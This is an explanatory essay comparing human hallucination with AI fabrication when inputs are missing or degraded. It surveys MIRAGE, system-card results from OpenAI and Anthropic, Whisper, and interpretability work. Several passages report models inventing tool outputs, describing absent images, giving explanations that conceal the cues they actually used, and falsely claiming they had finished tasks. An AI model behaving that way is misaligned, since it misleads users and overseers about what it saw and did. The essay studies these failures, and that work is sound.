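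Neither account alone predicts the mixed results from patients. *Multisensory perceptual and causal inference is largely preserved in medicated post-acute individuals* reports that some studies comparing people with schizophrenia and healthy people have found overweighted priors, while others have found underweighted priors. Strong priors don't seem to be a general trait in healthy people either. In *No common factor for illusory percepts*, Lhotka, Ischebeck and colleagues (2023) tested 82 adults. Those who saw more faces and other objects in noise or in photographs of clouds and trees also tended towards delusional ideas, but they were no more prone to illusions in which a picture flips between two interpretations.

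### A lax threshold for reporting

People may sometimes report things they did not perceive. The students who pressed the button for "White Christmas", for example, may have done so on little evidence. A low threshold for reporting should also produce more correct reports of real sounds. Fry and colleagues describe an experiment by Howells, who told participants that they would keep their jobs only if they judged colours accurately. These participants reported more false colours than people in a similar study with nothing at stake, but it is not known whether they saw more colours or only reported more.

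In the model that Buck and colleagues use, the observer answers yes when the sum of the log-odds for the percept and the log-odds for the reward is at least zero. Adding 2 to either term produces the same answers. Confidence in the percept distinguishes the two changes, since it rises with the expectation of a signal but not with the reward for reporting one.

Powers and colleagues found lax thresholds in people who heard voices. They argue that perception was still responsible, because the groups differed in the perceptual part of the fitted model and not in the decision part. But the decision parameter they show measures random noise, so the fitted model might have represented a lax threshold as a heavier prior. Their argument therefore depends heavily on the brain scans.

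Buck and colleagues compared the candidates by giving simulated observers one fault at a time. They looked for two patterns repeatedly found in people prone to hallucinations, a greater tendency to report signals and more confidence in false alarms. Slow learning, which is one way to read "strong prior", produced neither. Extra sensory noise raised confidence in false alarms but not the tendency to report signals. A sound observer would have become less confident, so this looks more like someone who overrates a noisy input. A bias towards expecting a signal, combined with slow learning, produced both patterns. The bias alone would have faded as the observer found out which trials had contained a signal, but slow learning kept the observer from correcting the wrong expectation, so the false alarms continued.

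### Adaptation to lost input

In Charles Bonnet syndrome, the brain may be healthy and adjusting to poor sight. Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2013), in *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, explored this with a deep Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network that can generate images as well as interpret them. They trained one network on simple shapes and another on handwritten digits, then blanked the input. Activity inside the networks dropped. When the researchers decoded the inner layers, they found blank images there too, so removing the input had not produced hallucinations.

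They then let every unit adjust its own excitability, as neurons do over hours or days:

change in excitability = rate × (usual activity − recent activity)

The decoded images stayed blank for a while. Then digits and shapes suddenly appeared, although the input was still empty, and activity recovered quickly. The rule only pushes each unit back towards its usual level of activity and contains nothing about digits or shapes. The networks returned to that level by producing the kinds of image they had learned.

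The networks' behavior matches the syndrome rather well, including the quiet period that can follow a sudden loss of sight. When Reichert and colleagues replaced the blank input with sparse random dots, the networks needed less adaptation before they hallucinated, which may help explain why patients' hallucinations sometimes stop when they lose their last remaining sight. When only the top half of the input was blank, the network hallucinated only in that half, and the hallucinations were mostly small shapes that would fit there. Even when the input was a single intact picture that never changed, the network eventually hallucinated objects that were not in it.

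The same rule causes problems when too little of the input is left to recognise, but it can help when enough remains. After the researchers blacked out 65% of the pixels in each picture, adaptation brought the networks' object recognition almost back to normal.

Adaptation over hours or days is too slow to explain the images people see within minutes of looking at uniform light. The networks also handled only tiny black-and-white pictures, and no part of the networks corresponds to believing that an image is real. The lack of belief matters little for Charles Bonnet syndrome, since patients usually know that the images aren't real.

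### How far the comparison with language models goes

Artificial networks can find in pure noise what they have learned to expect. Google researchers took an image network trained to recognise bananas and had it enhance anything banana-like in noise until bananas appeared. Nour and Nour (2017), in *Perceptual distortions and deceptions*, use this to illustrate an overweighted prior. But the Google researchers deliberately strengthened the expectation, so the result doesn't show that a network would do this unprompted. Nour and Nour also point out that patients' hallucinations are often bizarre and unexpected in context, which is a problem for any theory based on expectation.

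For language models there is a more exact argument. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the beginning "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish". Their explanation is that every training document has a hidden concept, such as the format of a short biography, which a model must infer to predict the text well. Its prediction is then an average over possible concepts:

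p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Informative examples concentrate the probability on one concept. If the prompt carries no information about the concept, p(concept | prompt) is just the prior.

Suppose a prompt asks for a description of a photo that is missing. In the training data, 95 of every 100 documents that open with a request to describe a photo go on to describe it, while 5 remark that there is no photo. If nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two cases, a perfect predictor starts a description 95% of the time. Its inference about the text is correct, but every description is fabricated. If the prompt also contains a clue that is 100 times as common in documents with no photo, the odds of a description fall from 19:1 to 19:100, a probability of about 16%. The clue is evidence that the photo is missing but provides no information about what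 it would have shown.

A model that gives two diagnoses probabilities of 60% and 40% may state one flatly in each answer, where a person could say they were unsure. Its uncertainty then appears only when someone repeats the question many times. Claude's melanoma diagnoses for the missing photograph varied little, which looks like the result of an overprecise prior. But they disappeared when the wording changed from "mole" to "lesion", so the prior can't have been a fixed expectation about skin pictures.

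Xie and colleagues analyze a simplified setting in which a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical process, generates the documents and the language model has learned their distribution exactly. They prove that predictions become optimal as examples accumulate, provided that each example adds more information about the concept than the prompt's unnatural format removes. Otherwise, they show only that errors shrink as the examples get longer. Their experiments used a small artificial dataset.

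The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes several later papers that extend the Bayesian reading, but *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, a requirement for Bayesian learning when the order of the examples doesn't matter. Roughly, imagining more data should not change a learner's average prediction. If I expect heads 70% of the time, picturing further tosses at that rate gives me no reason to expect 75%. A model that violates the property can become more confident in a prediction because of data it generated itself.

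Another difference, unrelated to Bayes, is that a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so it cannot adapt to deprivation from one conversation to the next as the networks of Reichert and colleagues did. Fixed weights resemble the combination that worked for Buck and colleagues, a biased expectation with little learning to correct it, although a model can still pick up corrections within a conversation.

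People also receive continuous input. Someone who thinks they heard their name can turn round, or wait to hear it again. A chatbot with no tools gets the prompt once and has to answer from that. An agent that can reopen a file or repeat a search is more like a person in this respect, but only if it does so.

I think the most important difference is that a model's own output becomes part of its next input. After it writes "melanoma", it predicts every later word from a text that contains "melanoma". In the documents it learned from, an earlier sentence was usually evidence of what the writer knew, but the model's own earlier sentences are evidence only of what it generated.

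With no usable sound, the variance for the listener in the dark room is 1. If the listener treats their own guess as a fresh observation with a precision of 1, the variance falls to 0.5. After nine such rounds the precision is 10 and the variance is 0.1, the same as for the listener with the overrated prior, though no sound has arrived. Nour and Nour mention a proposal that the brain makes this mistake in some illnesses, treating its own predictions as new sensory data. A language model won't necessarily do this, because training could teach it to discount its own words.

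People have some trouble discounting their own guesses too. In a second experiment by Batkovskyte and colleagues, 98 people heard a very unclear word, either typed a guess or read a suggestion on the screen, and then heard clearer and clearer versions. The researchers made guesses and suggestions right about half the time each, partly by changing the word that followed to match the typed guess. People held on to their own wrong guesses longer than to wrong suggestions, especially if they were prone to hallucinations. They had been told that the suggestions came from imperfect speech-recognition software, which may have made the suggestions easier to drop.

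### Predictions that would tell the accounts apart

For a sound observer, answers drift towards the prior as the signal falls, and confidence falls with them. Each fault should depart from this in its own way:

| | Overprecise prior | Overrated input | Lax threshold | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded effect | False reports rise as signal falls | False reports rise as noise grows | More reports at every level, true and false | Nothing at first, then a sudden onset |
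| Content | Typical of the context, whatever the noise | Changes with the particular noise | The best guess available | Varied, from past experience, fitted to the gap |
| Confidence | Too high | Too high | Low | No prediction |
| Growth with time | None | None | None | Over hours or days |
| Silence against noise | Possible in both | Noise only | Mostly noise | Both, but sooner in noise |

Testing the content row on a language model means comparing its descriptions of static with those it gives when there is no picture. If the descriptions are much the same, they come from the prior. If they change with the pattern of the static, the model is treating noise as signal. Blank and noisy attachments need separate tests, because a model might recognise the blank as empty and still report content in the noise.

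A language model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so if it fabricates more as the conversation goes on without any new input, the accumulated text must be responsible. Researchers can look for this effect within a single long answer, where later sentences may be more specific or more certain than the opening ones.

Confidence is the hardest row to test because a model's stated confidence is also generated text. A second measure is how much its answers vary over repeated runs. Instructions provide another test because they can change the threshold, as can scoring rules that reward guessing. Telling a model to abstain when unsure should remove most fabrications if the only problem is a lax threshold, but far fewer if the model assigns them a high probability.

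## Testing a model with the input removed

The simplest way to remove all signal from an input is to delete the input. In an input-removal test, a researcher asks a model the same question with and without an image, file, recording or tool result, keeps the rest of the prompt unchanged, and compares the answers. *Mirage Probes* (2026) writes the two answers as M(x, q) and M(∅, q), where M is the model, x the image, q the question and ∅ the absence of an image. The second answer shows whether the model detects that the image is missing. If it describes a picture anyway, a grader can tell that the description is fabricated without comparing it with anything.

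After the tester deletes the image, a question such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" still implies that there is one. The model has enough evidence to tell that the image is missing, because an attached image would add a block of tokens to the prompt.

Some researchers send a useless picture instead of none. The tests in *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) use blank, noisy and unrelated images. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), Ahmed, Miah and colleagues gave ten models an all-black image or a picture of the wrong thing. The models answered as if the useless picture were the one in the question in 45% to 88% of replies, depending on the model. Replies to wrong pictures are also harder to grade. Two people who checked a sample disagreed on 13 of 140 replies to black images and on 46 of 140 replies to wrong pictures of the right kind, such as another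 patient's X-ray.

### Questions about pictures that nobody attached

For *MIRAGE*, which came out in March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them to models with no pictures attached. The set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including brain scans, birds, circuit diagrams, floor plans and handwritten notes. The researchers added the sentence "Answer based on the image." to questions that also made sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, and gave no other instructions.

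OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the replies, counting each one as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty. The rule was lenient because a model could invent a tumour, add that it wasn't sure, and pass. Even so, the models described nonexistent pictures with full confidence more than 60% of the time on average. The models tested included GPT-5 itself, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer versions of a model sometimes had higher mirage rates than older ones.

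Two small additions to the prompt raised the rates further. The first, an instruction to base statements "on the visual evidence in the data", pushed most models to between 90% and 100%. Testers often use this instruction because it improves accuracy when there is a picture. The second, the line "Number of attachments: 1", imitates what software may add when a user uploads a file. Models usually detect a missing image more often in their makers' chat apps than through the API, the interface that programmers use, but adding this line removed that advantage.

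Neither addition gives any information about what the picture would show, but both make it more likely that a picture exists. If a model treated such a line as evidence, it could go from describing a picture 60% of the time (odds of 3 to 2) to 95% (odds of 19 to 1) even if the line were only about 13 times as common in prompts with pictures as in prompts without them.

People also respond to this kind of suggestion, as the army trainees in opaque goggles did. But none of the trainees believed anything was there, whereas a model in this state describes a picture without any caveat, much as a patient with Anton's syndrome describes a room.

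### What the models described

The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported the Texas licence plate BYR 3342 from a photograph that did not exist, and 98 people in a missing picture of a crowd. When asked to name the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with correct anatomical detail. Gemini 3 Pro identified the language of a newspaper as Spanish, but when the researchers reduced its reasoning, it answered Chinese and quoted fragments of the text.

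If each reply is a draw from a broad prior, we would expect the replies to disagree like this, even though each one sounds confident.

*MIRAGE* tested what a model invents when a user wants a diagnosis by asking Gemini 3 Pro about a mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, 200 times each. Every prompt referred to an attached image that was missing. "Normal" and no diagnosis were both among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Some of the most frequent diseases were urgent, such as melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

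The prompt may account for part of this bias. The wording was a request for a "final diagnosis" of "my" scan, and people usually have a reason for getting a brain scan. Given a Phantom-0 question about whether a chest X-ray showed anything abnormal, GPT-5 wrote a full radiology report describing a healthy chest.

Another part may come from the pictures that models learn from. Ahmed and colleagues point out that standard training data contains no questions with missing or mismatched images, so training neither rewards nor penalises any particular answer to one. They then suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the pictures that the question makes likely:

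p(answer | question, no image) = Σ p(answer | question, image) × p(image | question)

This has the same form as the Bayesian account of in-context learning, with possible pictures in place of hidden concepts. Pictures tend to end up in training data because they show something noteworthy. Suppose 70% of the mole photographs in a model's training data showed melanomas. A model that read such photographs perfectly would then diagnose melanoma 70% of the time when the photograph was missing, although very few moles are cancerous.

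Ahmed and colleagues simplify this further by treating the model as answering about the single most likely picture. Averaging should produce a spread of diagnoses over many runs, as Gemini 3 Pro did. Answering about the most likely picture should produce nearly the same diagnosis each time, which is closer to the 94 melanomas in 100 runs that Vohra got from Claude Opus 4.7. Neither version explains why Claude stopped diagnosing melanoma when "mole" was changed to "lesion". The formula assumes that the model will answer, and has no term for the chance that it notices the picture is missing. Ahmed and colleagues also assume that the model fills in the missing picture; they did not observe this inside a model.

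### Right answers without the picture

Models can do surprisingly well on vision benchmarks without seeing any images. *MIRAGE* took six widely used benchmarks, removed the pictures or video frames, and gave the questions to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the visuals. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, with the medical ones near the top of that range.

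Chance explains some of this. Tossing a coin gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so compared with a model that scores 80%, a coin "keeps" 62.5% of the accuracy. One of the six benchmarks, a set of radiology questions called VQA-RAD, consists entirely of yes-or-no questions. For three others, the researchers give enough detail about GPT-5.1 to take out the effect of guessing:

| Benchmark | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
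|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |

The last column subtracts the random-guessing score from both accuracies before dividing them. That score is 25% for MMMU-Pro, which has four options per question, and 20% for the other two, which have five. GPT-5.1 therefore kept about half of its above-guessing accuracy without the images.

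That half must come from the wording of the questions and options, from general knowledge, or from benchmark questions that leaked into the training data. To test how much a model could learn from wording, the researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a held-out test from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models that were given the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The people or programs that write test questions leave patterns in them that a model can learn.

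How much an image adds depends heavily on the questions. Its contribution, in bits, is the uncertainty about the answer given the question alone, minus the uncertainty given both the question and the image. Ahmed and colleagues compared accuracy with and without images in ten domains, from chest X-rays to scanned documents, though they did not measure this quantity directly. The images added between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the domain.

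A benchmark question without its picture therefore still carries some signal. A right answer to one isn't necessarily a fabrication, but the model fabricates its explanation of how it reached that answer. In the Stanford tests, the models often left out the textual clue they had probably used and described a picture that would justify the answer. A doctor reading such an explanation would think the model had examined a scan.

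The researchers also tried to build benchmarks that require images, by removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without them. About a quarter of the questions remained. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, and the two Gemini models scored 22% and 23%. These scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. But the filter kept questions whose wording had led all three models to a wrong answer. A model that relies on the wording will do worse on those than on ordinary questions, so the drop makes the models seem worse at using images than they are.

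### Telling the model to guess

GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image was missing. *MIRAGE* compared two conditions. In the ordinary one, the model received the questions without their images. In the other, the prompt also included a statement that the image "has been removed for this question" and an instruction to take a best guess. Accuracy was lower in the second condition on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, the model scored lower in 23 subjects when told to guess, higher in 5 and the same in 2. If the subjects are independent, a split that uneven would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries.

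The cue changed which option the model chose. A low threshold for answering cannot explain this, because the instructions required the model to choose exactly one option in both conditions.

The researchers think the model works in two modes. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from what the question states. When it proceeds as if there were a picture, it also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. They inferred this from the scores, without looking inside the model.

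Another possible explanation is that the model is imitating its training text. In that text, a question about a picture usually comes with an answer from someone who could see it, and such answers are mostly right. A remark that the picture is missing is more likely to come before a guess, and guesses are often wrong. A model that imitated both kinds of text faithfully would score higher when asked about a missing picture as if it were there than when told it was missing, though it has no picture in either case.

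The result may also have occurred simply because the added sentence moved the prompt away from the benchmark's usual format. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose on two benchmarks when the prompt merely named the benchmark, which suggests that the name helped the model recall something from training. Telling GPT-5.1 to guess may have made such recall less likely.

A further test could separate these explanations by telling the model that the image is missing but asking it to answer as an expert who had seen the image would. If accuracy recovered, the kind of writer the model imitates would matter more than whether the prompt implies an image. The comparison also needs repeating with other models, since the researchers ran it only on GPT-5.1.

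If the effect holds up, a cue that an input exists makes a model more likely to answer, and it can also improve the answers while making the explanation false. A developer who looked only at accuracy would then prefer a model that describes a picture it was never given to one that reports that the picture is missing.

### OpenAI's missing images and broken tools

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how much training can change these rates. OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and measured how many replies were deceptive. It counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents what the model did or how it reasoned. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, gave a deceptive reply 87% of the time, while its successor, gpt-5-thinking, did so 9% of the time.

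In a second test, the model was supposed to answer questions by browsing the web, but its browsing tools did not work. o3 gave a deceptive reply 61% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 11%. Unlike with a missing image, if a broken tool returns an error code, the prompt explicitly states that something went wrong. A model that still invents search results has therefore ignored the error message as well as the missing results.

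The two tests closely resemble exercises from gpt-5-thinking's training, in which OpenAI disabled tools or deleted images and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. The low rates therefore show that a model can learn to notice familiar kinds of gap, but they are weaker evidence that it will notice unfamiliar ones. On AbstentionBench, a public collection of questions that are unanswerable or leave out something essential, o3 abstained on 44% of the questions where it should have, and gpt-5-thinking on 53%.

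These figures are hard to reconcile with the Stanford ones, because GPT-5 was one of the models that together averaged more than 60% on Phantom-0. The questions and grading rules differed, and the Stanford researchers ran GPT-5 with its reasoning switched off. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap. A score on one input-removal test is evidently a poor predictor of the score on another.

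### Anthropic's missing attachments and tools

Anthropic tests for a wider range of missing inputs. In April 2026, it tested Claude Mythos Preview on two sets of 500 prompts. In the first set, the user asks the model to run code, read a file, execute a shell command or query a database, but the model has no tool to do it. In the second, the prompt refers to something that isn't there, such as an attachment, an earlier conversation or the contents of an unfilled template slot. An honest reply states that the tool is unavailable or requests the missing content.

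Earlier Claude models often invented both the tool call and a block of results, as if a database had returned them. Claude Mythos Preview consistently said it had no such tool and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run.

According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary that gives the values from Anthropic's charts, Claude Opus 4.6 avoided fabrication on only 26% of the tool prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 on 35% and Claude Mythos Preview on 85%. The figure for Opus 4.6 is artificially low because Anthropic had picked prompts on which that model tended to hallucinate. The low figure for Opus 4.5 is harder to dismiss because the prompts were chosen for another model's failures, although closely related models may well fail on the same prompts.

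In June 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos 5, which at that point was the most capable model it had trained. The share of replies with fabricated content was:

| Model | Tool unavailable | Reference missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 15% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 13% | 18% |

With 500 prompts in each set, a difference of two or three points could be due to chance, but the difference between 18% and 9% is too large to be. So a more capable model is not necessarily better at noticing that something is missing.

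Anthropic attributes the rise to a general inclination to attempt an answer. It thinks this inclination led Claude Mythos 5 both to answer more knowledge questions correctly than earlier models and to invent missing context. If so, the model has a lax threshold for answering. The explanation fits the comparison with Claude Opus 4.8 well, because that model had improved its scores on knowledge questions mainly by abstaining when unsure.

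This explanation works less well for the comparison with Claude Mythos Preview. The two Mythos models gave wrong answers to knowledge questions about equally often, yet Mythos 5 fabricated three times as often when a reference was missing. If a single threshold applied to all kinds of question, Mythos 5 should also have had a higher rate on the tool prompts, but the two models were about level there. Noticing that an attachment is missing may be partly a separate skill from recognising that one doesn't know a fact.

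In September 2026, Anthropic relied on an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.1, in which AI models converse with the model and then grade it. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to hallucinate inputs or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But Anthropic lists impossible tasks among the audit's blind spots, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the results. Summarising a missing attachment is an impossible task, so the improvement may apply mostly to inputs that the model invents during work it could otherwise do.

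Other kinds of honesty did not improve. When a prompt pushed Mythos 5.1 to contradict its stated belief, its answers stayed consistent with that belief 85% of the time, compared with 91% for Mythos 5.

### Speech recognition in silence

In the tests so far, the wording of a request suggested that an input existed. A speech recogniser normally works without a request. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, transcribes speech in 30-second windows and pads shorter recordings with silence. Even an empty recording therefore gives the model a full-length input, whereas a missing image adds nothing to the prompt.

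Koenecke and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, ran Whisper twice on 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and can cause long pauses in speech. They compared the two sets of transcripts because invented text tends to change from one run to the next. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. In one, Whisper followed a remark about a boy and an umbrella with invented text about a knife and the killing of several people. The researchers classed 38% of the invented passages as harmful because they described violence, made up facts about people or imitated an authority.

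Whisper invented text more often when less of the recording contained a voice. That fits the idea that it fabricates when the signal drops, but people who pause a lot may also speak in other ways that make them harder to transcribe. The method would also have missed any invention that was identical both times, so the true rate may be above 1%.

Recordings without any speech provide a more direct test. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański and colleagues (2025) played Whisper a large collection of these recordings, and Whisper produced words for roughly 40% of them. Much of the output consisted of a few stock phrases, such as "thank you" and "thanks for watching". Because the same phrases appeared for many different sounds, they probably came from Whisper's prior rather than from details of the noise.

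The prior depends on the audio Whisper has already processed. When a speaker paused, Whisper could continue their story, but it tended to output sign-offs when a recording contained no speech at all.

The sign-offs probably come from captions in the training data. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford et al., 2022) describes training Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. Captions on online videos sometimes thank the viewer or credit the subtitler while only music is playing. If enough of the training data looked like that, Whisper learned to produce phrases like "thanks for watching" when no one is speaking, because they are good predictions of the caption even though they are false reports of what someone said. OpenAI has not released the training data, so outsiders can't count such captions, but it is hard to see where else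 the phrases would come from.

Whisper's training data included stretches without speech, so Ahmed and colleagues' explanation for missing images doesn't carry over directly. Radford and colleagues trained the model to signal when a window of audio contains no speech. OpenAI's software discards a window if the probability of that signal is above 0.6 and the model gave a low probability to the words it wrote. A stock phrase to which the model gave a high probability can therefore stay in the transcript even when the model has correctly signalled that there was no speech.

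In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of the model that produce the inventions. They switched off its attention heads one at a time; these components carry information from one position in the text to another. On a collection of city noises, 3 of the 20 heads accounted for more than 75% of the inventions. Retraining only those three on sounds without speech cut inventions by more than 80% and made transcription of real speech only slightly worse. The tendency to write words over noise is thus largely separate from the ability to transcribe.

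### Near-empty prompts

A chat model can also produce specific content from a prompt that contains almost nothing. Software passes a conversation to the model as one long text, with special markers that show whose turn it is. In *Magpie*, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 3 chat models only the opening markers, up to the point where the user's message would begin. The models then wrote a plausible user question.

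Xu and colleagues repeated this until they had 4 million questions, had the models answer them, and selected 300,000 of the better question-answer pairs. They trained a version of Llama 3 that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant on these pairs. On some tests, the resulting model did about as well as Meta's chat version, which Meta had trained on more than 10 million examples.

The template shows that a user is about to speak but not what about, so the questions the model generates are close to a direct sample of its prior about what users ask. They are fluent and specific, and no person asked them, so they might seem to be the clearest case of making things up from nothing.

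The user messages a model invents when it has no input don't count as confabulation, because the model isn't presenting them as fact or as something it read. A question about how to prune roses, for example, contains no claim that needs support. An invented user might mention a job or an illness, but these details are fictional, like those of a character in a story.

The same behaviour can become confabulation when someone is relying on the result. The older Claude models that wrote out database results were also continuing a transcript in another party's voice, but a user had asked for those results and would take the invented block for the database's reply. The same problem could occur if a bug made a chat service send the bare template. The model might write a question and answer it, and the user might see only the answer, which would look like a reply to something they had said.

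## Testing a model with the input degraded step by step

An input-removal test measures a model's behavior only when the input is gone. As a picture degrades, a model might fabricate steadily more, answer soundly until the picture becomes unreadable, or fabricate most when the picture is half legible and abstain once it is black. To distinguish these patterns, a researcher has to degrade the input in steps and repeat the question at each step.

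Degrading the input in several steps also helps rule out answers that match by chance. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will give the same answer with and without the picture half the time. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, therefore blurred each picture to seven levels, until no outlines remained. Independent guesses would match the original answer at all seven levels for only 1 in 128 questions. Across twelve benchmarks and three small models, 45% to 58% of answers at the strongest blur matched the answer to the clear picture, but only 29% to 48% stayed the same at all seven levels.

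A model's guesses at different blur levels are not really independent, since a model that leans towards "yes" will give that answer at every level. Heavy blur also leaves colours and the rough layout. Even so, many of the answers that stay the same can't have depended on the details that the blur removed. On a set of questions about which objects a picture contains, overall accuracy fell from 93% to 57%, but the answers that never changed were still 93% correct. One model, when asked what some cows were eating, answered "hay" at every level, although the correct answer was grains. As the blur increased, its explanation moved from what the picture showed to what cows usually eat.

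### Designing a graded test

The researcher should fix the levels of damage in advance and give every model the same damaged items. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) does this by tying the random seed for each picture's noise to the picture's number. It also damages pictures and text in separate runs, so a change in the answers has only one possible source.

Noise and blackouts need separate runs too. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) blacks out half, three quarters or all of a picture, or mixes in random noise in the same proportions. The fully black picture is a useful last step because it carries no information about the scene, but the model can still detect that it received a file.

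The test must also allow the model to abstain. If it can only choose between "yes" and "no", its accuracy will fall towards chance as the signal disappears, whether or not it has any tendency to fabricate.

The hardest part is working out how much signal each step removes. Blacking out half a picture may remove all the signal or none, depending on where the relevant object is. In *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), accuracy held up fairly well under moderate blur and collapsed under heavy blur, so equal steps of blur don't remove equal amounts of information. A sudden jump in fabrication could simply mean that the picture became unreadable at that step. Asking people to answer from the same degraded pictures would show where that happens.

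### A medical model with an option to abstain

Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, tested MedGemma, a medical model from Google, on pictures that they degraded in 14 steps from clean to completely black. They used only cases that MedGemma had answered correctly and confidently from the clean picture. At every step they asked each question both with and without an option to abstain, and the figures below come from the version with that option. They looked for a breaking point, the first step at which confident, correct answers were no more common than correct answers would be if MedGemma always gave the same answer.

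| Pictures and damage | Answered at the breaking point | Wrong at the breaking point | Answered from a black picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas, noise | 64.8% | 37.9% | 0% |
| Retinas, blur | 16.0% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Skin lesions, noise | 100% | 63.6% | 100% |
| Skin lesions, blur | 100% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Radiology (yes or no), noise | 84.4% | 17.2% | 88% |
| Radiology (yes or no), blur | 86.7% | 19.5% | 88% |

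MedGemma gave more wrong answers for damaged pictures of retinas than for clean ones, but none for black ones. With skin lesions, it kept answering and diagnosed every black picture as actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage. The same model showed both patterns illustrated by the two imaginary models in the first section.

The abstention option came last in the original list. When Hao and Floresca moved it to the beginning or the middle, MedGemma stopped abstaining on black retina pictures, and its answer rate rose from 0% to 100%. The pictures carried no signal in any of these tests, so the layout of the question must have caused the change.

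Reordering the options also changed answers to clean pictures. With the options reversed, only 40% of the skin cases were still confidently correct. Hao and Floresca had picked cases with no errors, so any change could only add errors. Part of the rise in wrong answers is therefore regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme result to look less extreme after any change.

### Reading a network with a sparse autoencoder

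In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect of weak signal inside transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer processes an input in a series of layers. After each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token of text or patch of a picture. In the image model they studied, each list had 768 numbers. A single number is hard to interpret because the network spreads most concepts over many numbers.

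A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites the list as a sum of items from a much larger vocabulary, in this case 49,152 "concepts":

activations ≈ Σ (strength of concept i × direction of concept i) + a constant

A concept here is a direction in the space of activations, and its strength is zero or positive. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this quantity small:

squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the strengths

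The second term penalises the autoencoder for using many concepts at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To find out what a concept stands for, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most.

### Concepts found in static

The image model was CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions and does not write text. Suresh and colleagues fed it 1.3 million pictures of random static and trained one autoencoder per layer, using only these activations. They then ran 50,000 ordinary photographs through CLIP and, for each concept in the autoencoders, collected the 16 photographs that activated it most.

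For many concepts, the 16 photographs had closely related labels. The last layer had concepts for elephants, jack-o'-lanterns and the faces of cats. Some concepts also passed a stricter test. The researchers added the concept's direction to CLIP's activations for 32 unrelated pictures, and CLIP gave all 32 the concept's label.

The experiment shows that CLIP's activations for static vary along directions that also pick out elephants, but not that CLIP detects elephants in static. CLIP learned to sort photographs, so a direction chosen at random in its later layers might also pick out elephants. Suresh and colleagues do not report a comparison with random directions. They trained a second set of autoencoders from different random starting points, and the two sets shared 35% of their concepts in the first three layers, 14% in the middle layers and about 25% in the later layers. The concepts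 found in static therefore depend heavily on the autoencoder.

### Scrambled pictures and text

In their shuffling experiments, Suresh and colleagues trained new autoencoders on normal photographs and text. They then cut each input into pieces, shuffled the pieces and counted the active concepts. In CLIP's sixth layer, an intact photograph activated 966 concepts on average. The count rose to 974 with 4 shuffled pieces, 987 with 16 and 1,004 with 64. For text they used Pythia, a language model with 160 million parameters. In its ninth layer, intact text activated 68 concepts, text shuffled in blocks of 30 words activated 71, and text shuffled word by word activated 149.

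The gains of 38 and 81 concepts differ greatly in relative size. The count for text more than doubled, while the count for images rose by 4% in CLIP's sixth layer and by less than 1% in every other layer. The autoencoder for the sixth layer also had an extremely small λ and used 966 concepts to describe 768 numbers. That is hardly sparse, so it's unclear how meaningful each concept is.

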